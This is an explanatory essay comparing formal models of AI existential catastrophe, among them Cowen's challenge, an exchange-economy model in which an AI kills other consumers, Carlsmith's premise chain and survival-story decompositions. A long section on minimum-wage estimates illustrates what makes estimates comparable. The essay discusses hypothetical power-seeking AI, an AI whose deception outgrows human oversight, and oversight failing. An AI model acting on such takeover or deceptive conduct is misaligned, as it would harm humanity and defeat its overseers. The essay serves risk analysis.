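# Formal Quantitative Models of AI Catastrophe and Whether They Can Be Compared

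## What a formal model of AI catastrophe is, and why economists asked for one

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A smaller number have tried to calculate how likely that is, using equations or chains of probabilities whose assumptions anyone can inspect. These formal models come from economics, philosophy, forecasting and safety engineering, and most of their builders worked separately. The word "catastrophe" covers different bad outcomes in different models, and existential catastrophe is the gravest kind.

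In the spring of 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that no such model existed. In *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself*, Cowen (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper that used "a formal model or calibration of some sort" to show a fairly high risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He took the answer as an admission that there was no such paper. People who ought to have known could not name one either, and one of them answered "zero". Cowen argued that if the chance of disaster is 99%, 80% or even 30%, somebody should be able to write down the basic mechanics. He added that the lack of a paper did not make claims of high risk wrong.

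He went further in May on EconTalk, economist Russ Roberts's podcast. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a post on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his remarks. With COVID or climate change, Cowen said, you can look at many models and decide whether you like them, "and then they're tested against data". He could not find such a model for AI extinction risk after some 20 years of serious discussion. The episode description, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, also includes his objection that the worriers are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

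Cowen was asking for peer review, explicit assumptions, and a test against data. Anyone willing to do the work can state their assumptions and submit them to a journal, but the test is harder. An epidemic model's forecast of next week's cases can be checked a week later. Nobody will ever check a model of human extinction that way, although some of its intermediate steps, such as how fast AI improves, do produce data. Epidemic models are also a little less reliable than the comparison implies. In COVID modelling, the equations for how the virus spread were firmer than the assumptions about how the public would behave, which were much closer to guesswork.

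### The replies

Some people answered that models already existed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which multiplies a series of conditional probabilities. The commenter correctly guessed that Cowen would not like it. Cowen had already looked at the papers people usually offered and found them "not close to counting".

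Others thought the request made no sense. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post asked how anyone ten million years ago could have built a model, testable against data, of the threat that the chimpanzees' descendants might pose to the ground sloths' descendants. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so the modeler would have had to make up stories about weapons. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter called any mathematics at this stage "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Both objections are reasonable, but they also apply to confident pessimists. If nobody can model the process, it is hard to justify a 99% probability of catastrophe.

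*Where's the foom?*, a post whose title uses slang for a sudden runaway jump in AI capability, sided with Cowen and asked why nobody had done for AI what physicists had done for other dangers. In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos took seriously the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and later physicists assessed whether particle colliders could make dangerous black holes. A commenter replied that those calculations could draw on physics, whereas no general science of intelligence exists. The author answered that Los Alamos had no complete science of society either, and that a model of one core step would be a start. Another participant recalled that American weapon designers, who did have the physics, still misjudged how one isotope of lithium would affect the yield of a hydrogen bomb.

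Richard Ngo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed that people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers. But he doubted that a formal model "would shed much light" (Ngo, 2023, *From the comments, on AI safety*). His own paper aimed to show that power-seeking AI was a credible scientific hypothesis, and he argued that anyone who accepted this should want it investigated, whether they put the chance at 10% or at 90%. That seems right for deciding whether to fund research, but less so for the policies Cowen was worried about. A costly restriction on AI development might be plainly worth it at 90% and debatable at 10%.

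A few people tried to build a model. One wrote a small simulation in which alignment improves for a while, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception outgrows human oversight. Its author reported that Cowen called it cool but not actual evidence. Another LessWrong commenter offered $300 for a model of how much capability each additional unit of resources adds. The commenter pointed out that compilers are already software that improves software, and they have not taken over the world. Any model of self-improving AI should therefore be checked against the past, and it needs more work if it implies that such an AI should have destroyed us in 1982.

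### A model written for economists

The LessWrong post *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* gave the most direct answer a year later. Its author admits to ignoring the challenge at first because the case looked simple enough to make without algebra, a modeller has enough freedom to get any result, and Cowen did not seem open to persuasion. The author suspects that others ignored it for the same reasons.

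The model starts from a textbook exchange economy. Each consumer owns some goods, trades at market prices, and picks the bundle it likes best among those it can afford. The author then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and gives it a choice, k, before trading begins. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else. If k = 1, it kills the other consumers and takes their goods. Its budget is therefore

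(1 − k) × (value of its own goods) + k × (value of everybody's goods).

The theorem is that an equilibrium with k = 1 always exists, and that no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off. The proof is short, because an agent that always prefers more cannot do better than owning everything. The author says that adding the term for k "feels almost like cheating". The theorem is useful because it makes sceptics say which assumption they reject. They may think that AI will never be able to kill everyone, that engineers will give it safe goals, or that AI systems will not pursue goals so single-mindedly.

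An easily missed assumption is that the economy has no production, so people matter to the AI only as owners of things it could take. A commenter asked what would happen if people could also make things that the AI wanted. Thompson (2025), in an economics paper, considers superintelligences with various stakes in human output. A monopolist that draws on that output has reason to act as "a rational autocrat rather than a ravager", and one with no long-term stake may still trade, because people can withhold what they would produce later. Humanity fares worse from one case to the next, but catastrophe is not inevitable in any of them. The two authors reach opposite conclusions largely because they differ on whether a superintelligence would want anything that living people can supply. The algebra makes this empirical question easier to find. Another economist, Szentes (2024), asks in *Natural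 Selection of Artificial Intelligence* whether market forces would contain a few machines whose code had changed slightly, or let them spread.

### Estimates, arguments and models

Most public estimates of AI risk are not backed by a model that anyone can inspect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. He was replying on X to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. According to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", worried that the technology might soon improve itself to a dangerous point, and did not explain how people would die. He gave a bare estimate, meaning a number without the reasoning behind it. Hubinger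 may well have reasons for it, but a reader who thinks the true figure is 1% cannot tell from the number where their reasoning differs from his.

An argument in steps supplies the reasons. For example, someone might argue that companies will build AI systems that can outmanoeuvre people, that some of those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to stop them. A critic can then attack a particular step. But the argument has no rule for getting from the steps to a conclusion of definite strength, and three steps can each be plausible even though all three together are unlikely. If each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three happen is 12.5%.

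A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, written as equations or conditional probabilities, from which someone calculates a conclusion. Carlsmith's chain of probabilities counts under this definition. Cowen probably wanted the narrower kind that economists build, in which the result follows from the incentives of the people and machines involved. A formal model does not have to produce a probability. The exchange economy, for example, yields a theorem about what an AI would choose but no probability that anyone will build that AI. Formality also does not make a conclusion more accurate, so a careful expert's hunch may be closer to the truth than a precise calculation from bad inputs.

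Any claim about risk can be taken apart in the same way, whether or not there is a model behind it.

| Part | Meaning | Hubinger's estimate | The exchange-economy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The event that counts as the catastrophe | AI kills all humans | The AI kills every other consumer |
| Time horizon | The period in which it has to happen | The next decade | None: a single choice before trading |
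| Conditions | What has to hold for the result to apply | Unclear | The AI is able to kill everyone |
| Structural assumptions | Which steps, causes and actors are in the model | Unstated | One AI, no production, more is always better |
| Parameters | The numbers taken as given | Unstated | No particular values: the result holds for any starting goods |

People leave out the conditions on an estimate more often than any other part. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition missing from the BBC passage. If the chance of extinction is 10% with poor safeguards and close to zero with good ones, and the two are equally likely, the overall chance is about 5%. One person could then quote 10% and another 5% without disagreeing about the risk.

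### Risk over time

Time horizons need some arithmetic. The hazard rate is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if it hasn't already happened. This correction is small over one year. Over ten years at the same rate, the cumulative hazard reaches 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, and the formula gives about 70%.

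We can also work backwards from a probability to a hazard rate. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105. If that hazard is spread evenly, it is roughly 1% a year, and the chance of extinction in the first five years is about 5%. But Hubinger called the present risk low, so he probably doesn't have an even spread in mind. If the hazard were zero for seven years and about 3.5% a year for the last three, the ten-year chance would still be 10%, but the five-year chance would be zero. These two cases would call for quite different timetables of precaution, but we can't distinguish them from the ten-year figure alone.

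### When two estimates are about the same thing

Two estimates are commensurable if they refer to the same quantity or can be converted to it, so that a difference between them is a disagreement about the world. Economists who argue about the minimum wage have this advantage because their rival theories make different predictions about employment, which is measured. People who argue about AI often lack it. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Scribner cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". Nobody can say whether this agrees with Hubinger's estimate, as it appears to, without a date for Amodei's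 figure and a view on how many such outcomes would kill everyone.

Estimates of different outcomes can sometimes be partially compared. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so its probability cannot exceed that of existential catastrophe over the same period and under the same conditions. Someone who puts existential catastrophe at 5% over Hubinger's decade therefore disagrees with him, even though they named different outcomes.

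Attempts to estimate the risk fall into six kinds. Probability decompositions split a catastrophe scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it. Takeover models describe when AI systems could take lasting power over humanity against its will, and what they would gain by doing so. Growth models trace what happens to technology and economic output as AI does more of the work, including AI research, and some add a chance of extinction. Race models treat AI developers as rivals who can move faster by giving up safety. Engineering risk assessments use methods from nuclear power, cybersecurity and insurance to work out how particular failures could combine and how much damage would follow. Elicited forecasts are probabilities that researchers collect from experts, professional forecasters or the public, and many of the other models depend on them for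 inputs.

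## How minimum-wage estimates came to be comparable

Economists have studied the minimum wage for nearly a century and still disagree about whether it reduces employment. But their estimates can now be compared, after decades of work and some bad-tempered exchanges.

### Two theories of one quantity

In the competitive model, employers take the market wage as given. A minimum wage is binding if it is higher than what employers would otherwise pay. *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation* (Zipperer 2022) describes two ways in which a binding minimum lowers employment in this model. Employers replace some low-wage workers with machines or better-paid staff. They also raise prices, so customers buy less and employers need fewer workers.

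In the monopsony model, employers have some power to set wages. An employer can have this power without being the only one in town, as long as some workers would stay if their pay fell slightly, perhaps because of a long commute to other jobs or the need for childcare. To attract more staff, such an employer has to raise pay for its existing staff as well as for new hires.

Suppose a restaurant employs 10 people at $10 an hour and each of them brings in $15 an hour. To attract one more worker, it must raise everyone's pay by 50 cents. The 11th worker would then cost $15.50 an hour, $10.50 in wages plus 50 cents for each of the other ten, so the restaurant stops at 10. Now suppose the law sets a minimum of $10.50. The restaurant has to pay everyone that much anyway, so the 11th worker costs only $10.50 and is worth hiring. Raising the minimum further keeps adding jobs until it reaches $15.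 Above that, workers cost more than they bring in, and the restaurant cuts jobs.

*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline 2025) gives a general version with two thresholds. The lower, w\*, is the wage the employer would choose without a minimum wage. The upper, w\*\*, is the wage at which the number of people it wants to employ equals the number willing to work there.

| Minimum wage | Employment | Price of the product |
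|---|---|---|
| Below w\* | No change | No change |
| Between w\* and w\*\* | Rises | Falls, because the firm produces more |
| Above w\*\* | Falls | Rises |

The last row matches the competitive model. A fall in employment after a minimum-wage rise is therefore compatible with both monopsony and the competitive model, but a clear increase is hard to reconcile with the competitive model. Prices provide a second test, and the evidence on them does not easily fit monopsony.

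### New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania's stayed at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. They subtracted the change in employment in Pennsylvania from the change in New Jersey, a method known as difference-in-differences, to remove the effect of anything that affected both states equally.

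Average employment, counting two part-timers as one full-time worker, rose from 20.4 to 21.0 per restaurant in New Jersey and fell from 23.3 to 21.2 in Pennsylvania. New Jersey's gain relative to Pennsylvania was 2.76 workers, or about 13%. Most of it came from Pennsylvania's losses, so the result depends on whether New Jersey's restaurants would have shrunk too if the law had not changed. Card and Krueger could check this using New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, which had little reason to react to the law. Those restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, close to the 2.28 lost in Pennsylvania.

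Neumark and Wascher (2000), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, replaced the telephone survey with payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains. Changes in employment varied three times as much in the survey as in the payrolls, which suggests that managers' survey answers were noisy. In the payroll data, New Jersey's employment fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania's.

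Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, then used payroll data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Employment had grown at a similar rate in the two states, or slightly faster in New Jersey. They traced the opposite result to a few restaurants with a single owner, who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records for an earlier study. They also studied the reverse case, a 1996 federal increase that raised the minimum in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, and found no relative job losses in Pennsylvania. Neither side persuaded the other, but they were arguing over whose records to trust, and those records could be checked against a government agency's.

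### Many borders at once

A local event could spoil a comparison across a single border. Dube, Lester and Reich (2010), in *Minimum Wage Effects Across State Borders*, extended the method to every pair of neighbouring American counties on opposite sides of a state line, about 300 pairs, from 1990 to 2006. They found no loss of restaurant jobs, even four years after a minimum-wage increase. They also argued that comparisons between distant states tend to produce spurious job losses, because employment trends differ between regions for reasons unrelated to the minimum wage.

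Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2024), in *What's Across the Border*, kept the design but compared the two sides of commuting zones that cross state lines instead of pairs of counties, arguing that these zones better approximate a local economy. Their estimates again showed job losses.

Dube, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities*, replied that the losses came from the 1990s. Between 2013 and 2019, the gap in minimum wages within these commuting zones grew by 0.14 in logarithms, or roughly 15%, while the gap in restaurant employment moved by only 0.01. That gives an elasticity of employment with respect to the minimum wage of −0.07. Starting from 1990 instead gives −0.71. Restaurant employment in the states that later raised their minimums was already falling behind when minimum wages hardly differed, so a calculation that starts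 in 1990 counts this earlier decline as an effect of the later increases. This is a strong objection to the older regressions. It is less useful against studies that look only at the years around each increase, such as one Neumark has since produced.

### A number without units

By this time economists had estimates for teenagers, restaurant staff, shop workers and others, under minimum wages that affected anywhere from a few workers to half of them. An elasticity with respect to the minimum wage can't be compared across these groups, because the same legal increase raises average pay much more in some of them than in others. The own-wage elasticity corrects for this:

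own-wage elasticity = (% change in a group's employment) ÷ (% change in the group's average wage),

where the minimum-wage rise causes both changes. If wages go up by 2% and employment goes down by 0.6%, the elasticity is −0.6 ÷ 2 = −0.3. The group's total pay still rises by about 1.4%, assuming that hours per worker stay the same, so job losses have used up 30% of the possible gain. At −1 they would use up all of it.

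*Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer 2024) shows why the correction matters with two invented cases. In one, a 10% rise in the minimum wage increases restaurant pay by 5% and cuts restaurant jobs by 1%. In the other, the same rise increases retail pay by 1% and cuts retail jobs by 0.2%. The first job loss is five times the second, but both own-wage elasticities are −0.2, so employers responded equally strongly to higher wages.

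The New Jersey results can be put on the same scale. Starting pay in the state's fast-food restaurants rose by about 10%, so Card and Krueger's 13% employment gain becomes an elasticity of roughly +1.3, and Neumark and Wascher's 4.6% loss becomes roughly −0.5. These conversions are crude because starting pay is not average pay, but they show how far apart the two teams' estimates were.

Under perfect competition, the own-wage elasticity measures how employers' demand for labour responds to the wage, so it should be negative. Under monopsony, it also reflects how many more people are willing to work at a higher wage, and can be close to zero or positive. Dube and Zipperer collected one estimate from each of 88 studies dating back to 1992, 72 of which had appeared in academic journals.

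| Published studies | Number | Median own-wage elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | −0.13 |
| Broad groups of low-wage workers | 21 | 0.02 |
| Narrower groups, such as teenagers or restaurant staff | 51 | −0.17 |
| Published 2000–2009 | 17 | −0.45 |
| Published 2020–2024 | 27 | 0.00 |

A median of −0.13 means that job losses offset about 13% of the potential gain in pay. The estimates vary widely. In 17% of the published studies, the elasticity is below −0.8, which Dube and Zipperer call a large negative effect. At the other end, *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (Wiltshire and colleagues, 2023) estimates +0.69 for fast-food workers after the minimum wage nearly doubled. The collection is still growing, and *Minimum Wage Own-Wage Elasticity Repository* (Dube and Zipperer, 2025) lists 97 studies.

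### What economists still dispute

Researchers still disagree most about the choice of comparison group. When Seattle raised its minimum wage, a team at Berkeley compared the city with a weighted blend of 45 counties and found no job losses, while a University of Washington team found many. UCLA Anderson Review's *Through the Minimum Wage Looking Glass* quotes the economist Edward Leamer, who thought such blends ridiculous. But the University of Washington data left out employers with several sites, which are thought to employ about 40% of the city's low-wage workers.

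The newest challenge uses the other side's method, the event study, which compares each state that raised its minimum wage with states that did not, in a fixed window around the date of the increase. In *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) found own-wage elasticities for restaurants between −0.57 and −1.44, depending on the specification, whereas an earlier event study had reported −0.03. They attribute the difference to choices such as which increases to count, whether to give large states more weight, and whether to divide employment by current population. In their unweighted estimates, population falls by nearly 1% after an increase, so employment per person can hold steady even as jobs disappear. Dividing by population hides job losses if the minimum wage caused people to leave, but is a reasonable correction if they left for other reasons,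 and the cause is hard to establish. This choice can't explain the whole difference, though, because they still find restaurant job losses when they divide by population.

Long-run effects are harder to measure, since firms may take years to automate or close. Excluding estimates that divide by current population, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that restaurant elasticities four years after an increase are nearly twice the average over the whole period. Part of that growth occurs because the wage gain, which is the denominator of the elasticity, shrinks over time. Dube and colleagues followed restaurants for up to six years and found no significant job losses.

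The ratio also becomes unreliable when a minimum wage barely changes a group's average pay. For the whole American workforce, one of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's specifications gives an own-wage elasticity of −649, with a standard error of about 85,000. Dube and Zipperer avoid such estimates by including only studies that find a clear rise in wages, but this rule affects the median. An earlier review by Neumark and a co-author included 33 American studies that the collection leaves out, nearly all because they lack a usable wage estimate, and only five of the 33 found job gains.

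Publication bias is another worry. If journals prefer striking or expected results, the published studies are a skewed sample of economists' work. Dube and Zipperer acknowledge some evidence of this but do not correct for it. Adding the unpublished papers in their collection moves the median only from −0.13 to −0.14, which is mildly reassuring, but this comparison still omits results that nobody wrote up.

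If monopsony explains why New Jersey restaurants hired more people after the minimum wage rose, they should also have sold more food at lower prices. But Card and Krueger estimated that meal prices before tax rose about 4% faster in New Jersey than in Pennsylvania, and concluded that neither the monopsony model nor the competitive model fitted all their findings. Several later studies could not rule out that firms pass the entire cost of a minimum-wage increase on to customers.

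Kline suggests some ways that a higher minimum wage could raise both employment and prices. One is that firms differ. Suppose the minimum wage rises by 1%. Half the firms are in the middle range of the monopsony model, so they hire 4% more people and cut prices by 0.5%. The other half are above that range, so they cut jobs by 2% and raise prices by 1%. Average employment then rises by 1% and average prices by 0.25%, although employment and prices move in opposite directions at every firm. Kline finds this less plausible for a narrow sector such as fast food. There, better-paid staff may instead give better service that customers will pay for, or restaurants may bring forward price rises they had already planned.

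A different prediction of monopsony theory fits the evidence better. *City Size, Monopsony, and the Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* (Jha, Kala and colleagues, 2025) finds smaller job losses in cities where workers change jobs less often, which is where employers should have more power over wages. The concentration of employment among a few firms, a more traditional measure of that power, did not consistently predict the losses.

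### Five conditions for comparability

Economists still disagree about the elasticity, but estimates of −1.4 and zero for the same restaurants and years cannot both be right. The history suggests that five conditions make such direct disagreement possible, and models of AI catastrophe may meet only some of them.

1. Researchers measure one outcome in the same way. Both sides count jobs, often from the same government records.
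2. They express the result as a number without units, so that a study of teenagers in the 1990s can sit beside one of restaurant staff in 2019. The own-wage elasticity came into wide use well after the New Jersey dispute, and until then many estimates were hard to compare.
3. The rival theories predict different values of that number. This holds only in part, since monopsony allows job losses when the minimum wage is high enough, and economists have had to look at prices and at differences between cities as well.
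4. There are many separate instances. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez had 138 minimum-wage increases to work with, so one peculiar state or one unreliable franchise owner need not decide the matter.
5. The disputes are about study design, such as which counties to compare or how long to wait, and not about what is being measured. The argument over dividing by population comes closest to breaking this condition, because jobs and jobs per head are different quantities. But researchers can calculate both from the same data and see how much the choice matters.

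## Breaking the risk into conditional probabilities

The best-known probability decomposition is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

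The last two columns of the table change his first five figures by 12 percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running product | 12 points lower | 12 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 53% | 77% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 68% | 92% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 28% | 52% |
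| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 53% | 77% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 28% | 52% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | **5.1%** | | **1.4%** | **14%** |

Multiplying the figures is valid only because each one assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The 65% for premise 4 assumes that people can build APS systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Without those assumptions, the chance of trillion-dollar damage by this route is about 14%. Someone who multiplied by 14% instead of 65% would count their doubts about the first three premises twice and get a final figure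 of about 1% instead of 5%.

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He allows a 20% chance that premise 2 is false because collections of specialised tools might do the work without planning or strategic awareness. He gives premise 3 only 40% because developers may be able to train away much of the dangerous behaviour or limit what deployed systems can do. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before premise 4 comes true, but doubts that every developer would heed them. For premise 5, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human power.

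As the table shows, moving five of the figures by 12 points each way changes the resulting probability by a factor of ten. Few people could say why premise 1 deserves 65% rather than 53%. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Several changes could have produced this. Setting the first two premises to 100%, as someone impressed by recent AI progress might, gives 9.9%. Doubling premise 3 to 80% instead gives 10.3%. These totals are nearly the same, but the first change calls for evidence about the speed of AI progress and the second for evidence about the difficulty of alignment.

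### An interactive version

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive computer model. Users enter a probability or a range for each premise, and the software carries their uncertainty through to the result. The model's builders separated disagreement between experts from uncertainty about the event itself because one AI expert may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters. Users can also give weight to general reasons for doubt, such as how often abstract arguments with many steps have turned out wrong. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to give these as much weight as the six premises.

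The builders hoped that a shared model would help opponents talk to each other, as one had in a dispute over disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations came to support the same plan. But the workshop found that several of Carlsmith's terms were much harder to define than an oil platform.

Premise 3 caused the most trouble. If safe systems are hard to build, somebody will probably build an unsafe one, but more careful developers may have built safe ones too, and those could help with defence. Anyone estimating premise 4 therefore has to average over very different worlds: one where safe AI systems are already in place to help with defence, one where a dangerous system appears too suddenly for any response, and one where every system is unsafe but problems build slowly. Some participants wanted to split premise 3 into how likely people are to build unsafe systems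 and how hard safe ones are to make.

The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 did not fit some takeovers. An AI system could gain power without doing measurable damage, either legally, because people keep giving it more responsibility, or through quiet manipulation. It was also unclear whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion. Participants found "advanced capability" in premise 1 too vague and suggested measurable skills such as hacking or producing propaganda. Most published forecasts are about AGI, which might lack the planning and strategic awareness of an APS system, so they can't simply be used as estimates of premise 1.

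Two people who both answer 40% to premise 5 may therefore have different events in mind, whereas economists who argue about the minimum wage can at least count the same jobs. Carlsmith accepts that his wording is too loose for a prediction market.

### When the inputs are uncertain

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow looked for other models that gave a probability for each step to catastrophe. The search turned up eleven sets of figures, from Carlsmith and ten reviewers, all using Carlsmith's structure. Froolow then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a modified version of the steps that assumed someone invents AGI, set no deadline, and excluded disasters that people deliberately use AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

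Froolow objected that this ignores how much the respondents disagreed. A computer picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The geometric mean, an average that gives low values more weight, was 1.6%.

A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose catastrophe needs four steps, and for each step we can't decide whether the chance is 10% or 90%. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying four averages gives 6.25%. But there are 16 equally likely combinations:

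| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| None | 1 | 0.01% |

The mean of the 16 results is still 6.25%, but the median is only 0.8%. A single combination accounts for about two-thirds of the mean. High and low values do not cancel out, because one low probability lowers the product and no later step can raise it.

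Froolow's conclusion that the risk is nearly ten times lower than most experts think doesn't follow. If we don't know which of the 16 combinations is true, our overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, 6.25%, and a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe is $6.25. The median indicates that further research would probably lower our estimate a lot and might raise it enormously. Froolow also makes this point, and it is a good reason to find out which steps are weak. The widest gap in the survey was over whether people could contain an AI that had already gained access to powerful resources. Respondents as a whole gave a 57% chance that such an AI would go on to disempower humanity, while the 14 self-described experts gave 76%.

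The simulation also assumes that the answers to different steps are unrelated, which Froolow acknowledges as a serious weakness. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may well think containment is hard too. If the four steps in the example were either all at 90% or all at 10%, with equal probability, the mean would be about 33% instead of 6.25%.

### Adding time

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that people dispute the structure of AI risk scenarios as well as the numbers. Froolow's second analysis kept most of Carlsmith's steps but added the time each one takes. This changed the question from whether AI ever reaches catastrophe to whether it does so before some other outcome.

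Three processes run side by side in this model. AI moves through the steps towards catastrophe, researchers work towards a full solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as a pandemic or a lasting world dictatorship may strike. The process that finishes first decides the outcome. Froolow ran the model thousands of times with inputs from the survey. Adding time to the model's structure lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third.

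The AI risk figure could hardly have gone up, because both additions give the race another way to end before AI causes a catastrophe. One of them, an unrelated disaster, lowers the figure without making anybody safer, although Froolow expected it to have little effect. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that cuts the risk to zero, which Froolow admits is probably unrealistic.

Other structural changes would raise the risk. The first essay concedes that Carlsmith's chain follows only one AGI, and that people who contain one may fail to contain the next. If ten systems were built in turn, each with an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be about 40%. The fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is good evidence that a model's structure affects its estimate, but it gives little reason to think the true risk is lower than Carlsmith's chain implies.

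### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, a paper that first appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025, start from the opposite end. They ask how humanity might survive, and find four main ways:

1. Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
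3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
4. Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. If each chance is 10% instead, the probability of destruction is 66%, and if each is 90%, it is 0.01%. As with Carlsmith's premises, the result varies widely with the inputs.

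Cappelen and his co-authors argue that this makes a risk below 5% hard to defend. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, we have to be more than 75% confident in alignment and oversight combined to keep the total below 5%. They doubt that anyone should be, partly because oversight would have to keep working for a few thousand years. Even a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. But the argument depends on the 80%. Someone who is more than 95% sure that AI will hit a plateau gets below 5% without trusting alignment or oversight.

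The survival-stories estimate of 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5% only by coincidence. The 50% figures behind it are illustrative, and the two models count different events. Carlsmith's estimate covers only the period up to 2070. He would also probably count as a catastrophe a world in which AI systems rule permanently but leave people free in their private lives, which the survival-stories model classes as survival. That model counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes.

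### Safeguards that fail together

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that 50% is not a neutral guess for the last safeguard. Some oversight methods rely on aligned AI, so they no longer work if alignment has failed. If these methods account for half of oversight's 50% chance of success, oversight has only a 25% chance of working after alignment has failed. The total risk is then 9.4% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75), which is 1.5 times the earlier figure. Grossi then splits oversight's chance of success equally among methods that rely on aligned AI, methods that rely on a research ban, and all others. Only the last group still works once both alignment and the ban have failed, which raises the total to 10.4%.

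This criticism doesn't apply to the formula itself, which already uses the probability that oversight fails given that everything else has failed. Grossi shows how easily people forget that condition. His own figures are no more reliable, because he gets them by treating each kind of oversight as equally likely. He admits that this principle is controversial, and dividing the methods of oversight differently would change the figures.

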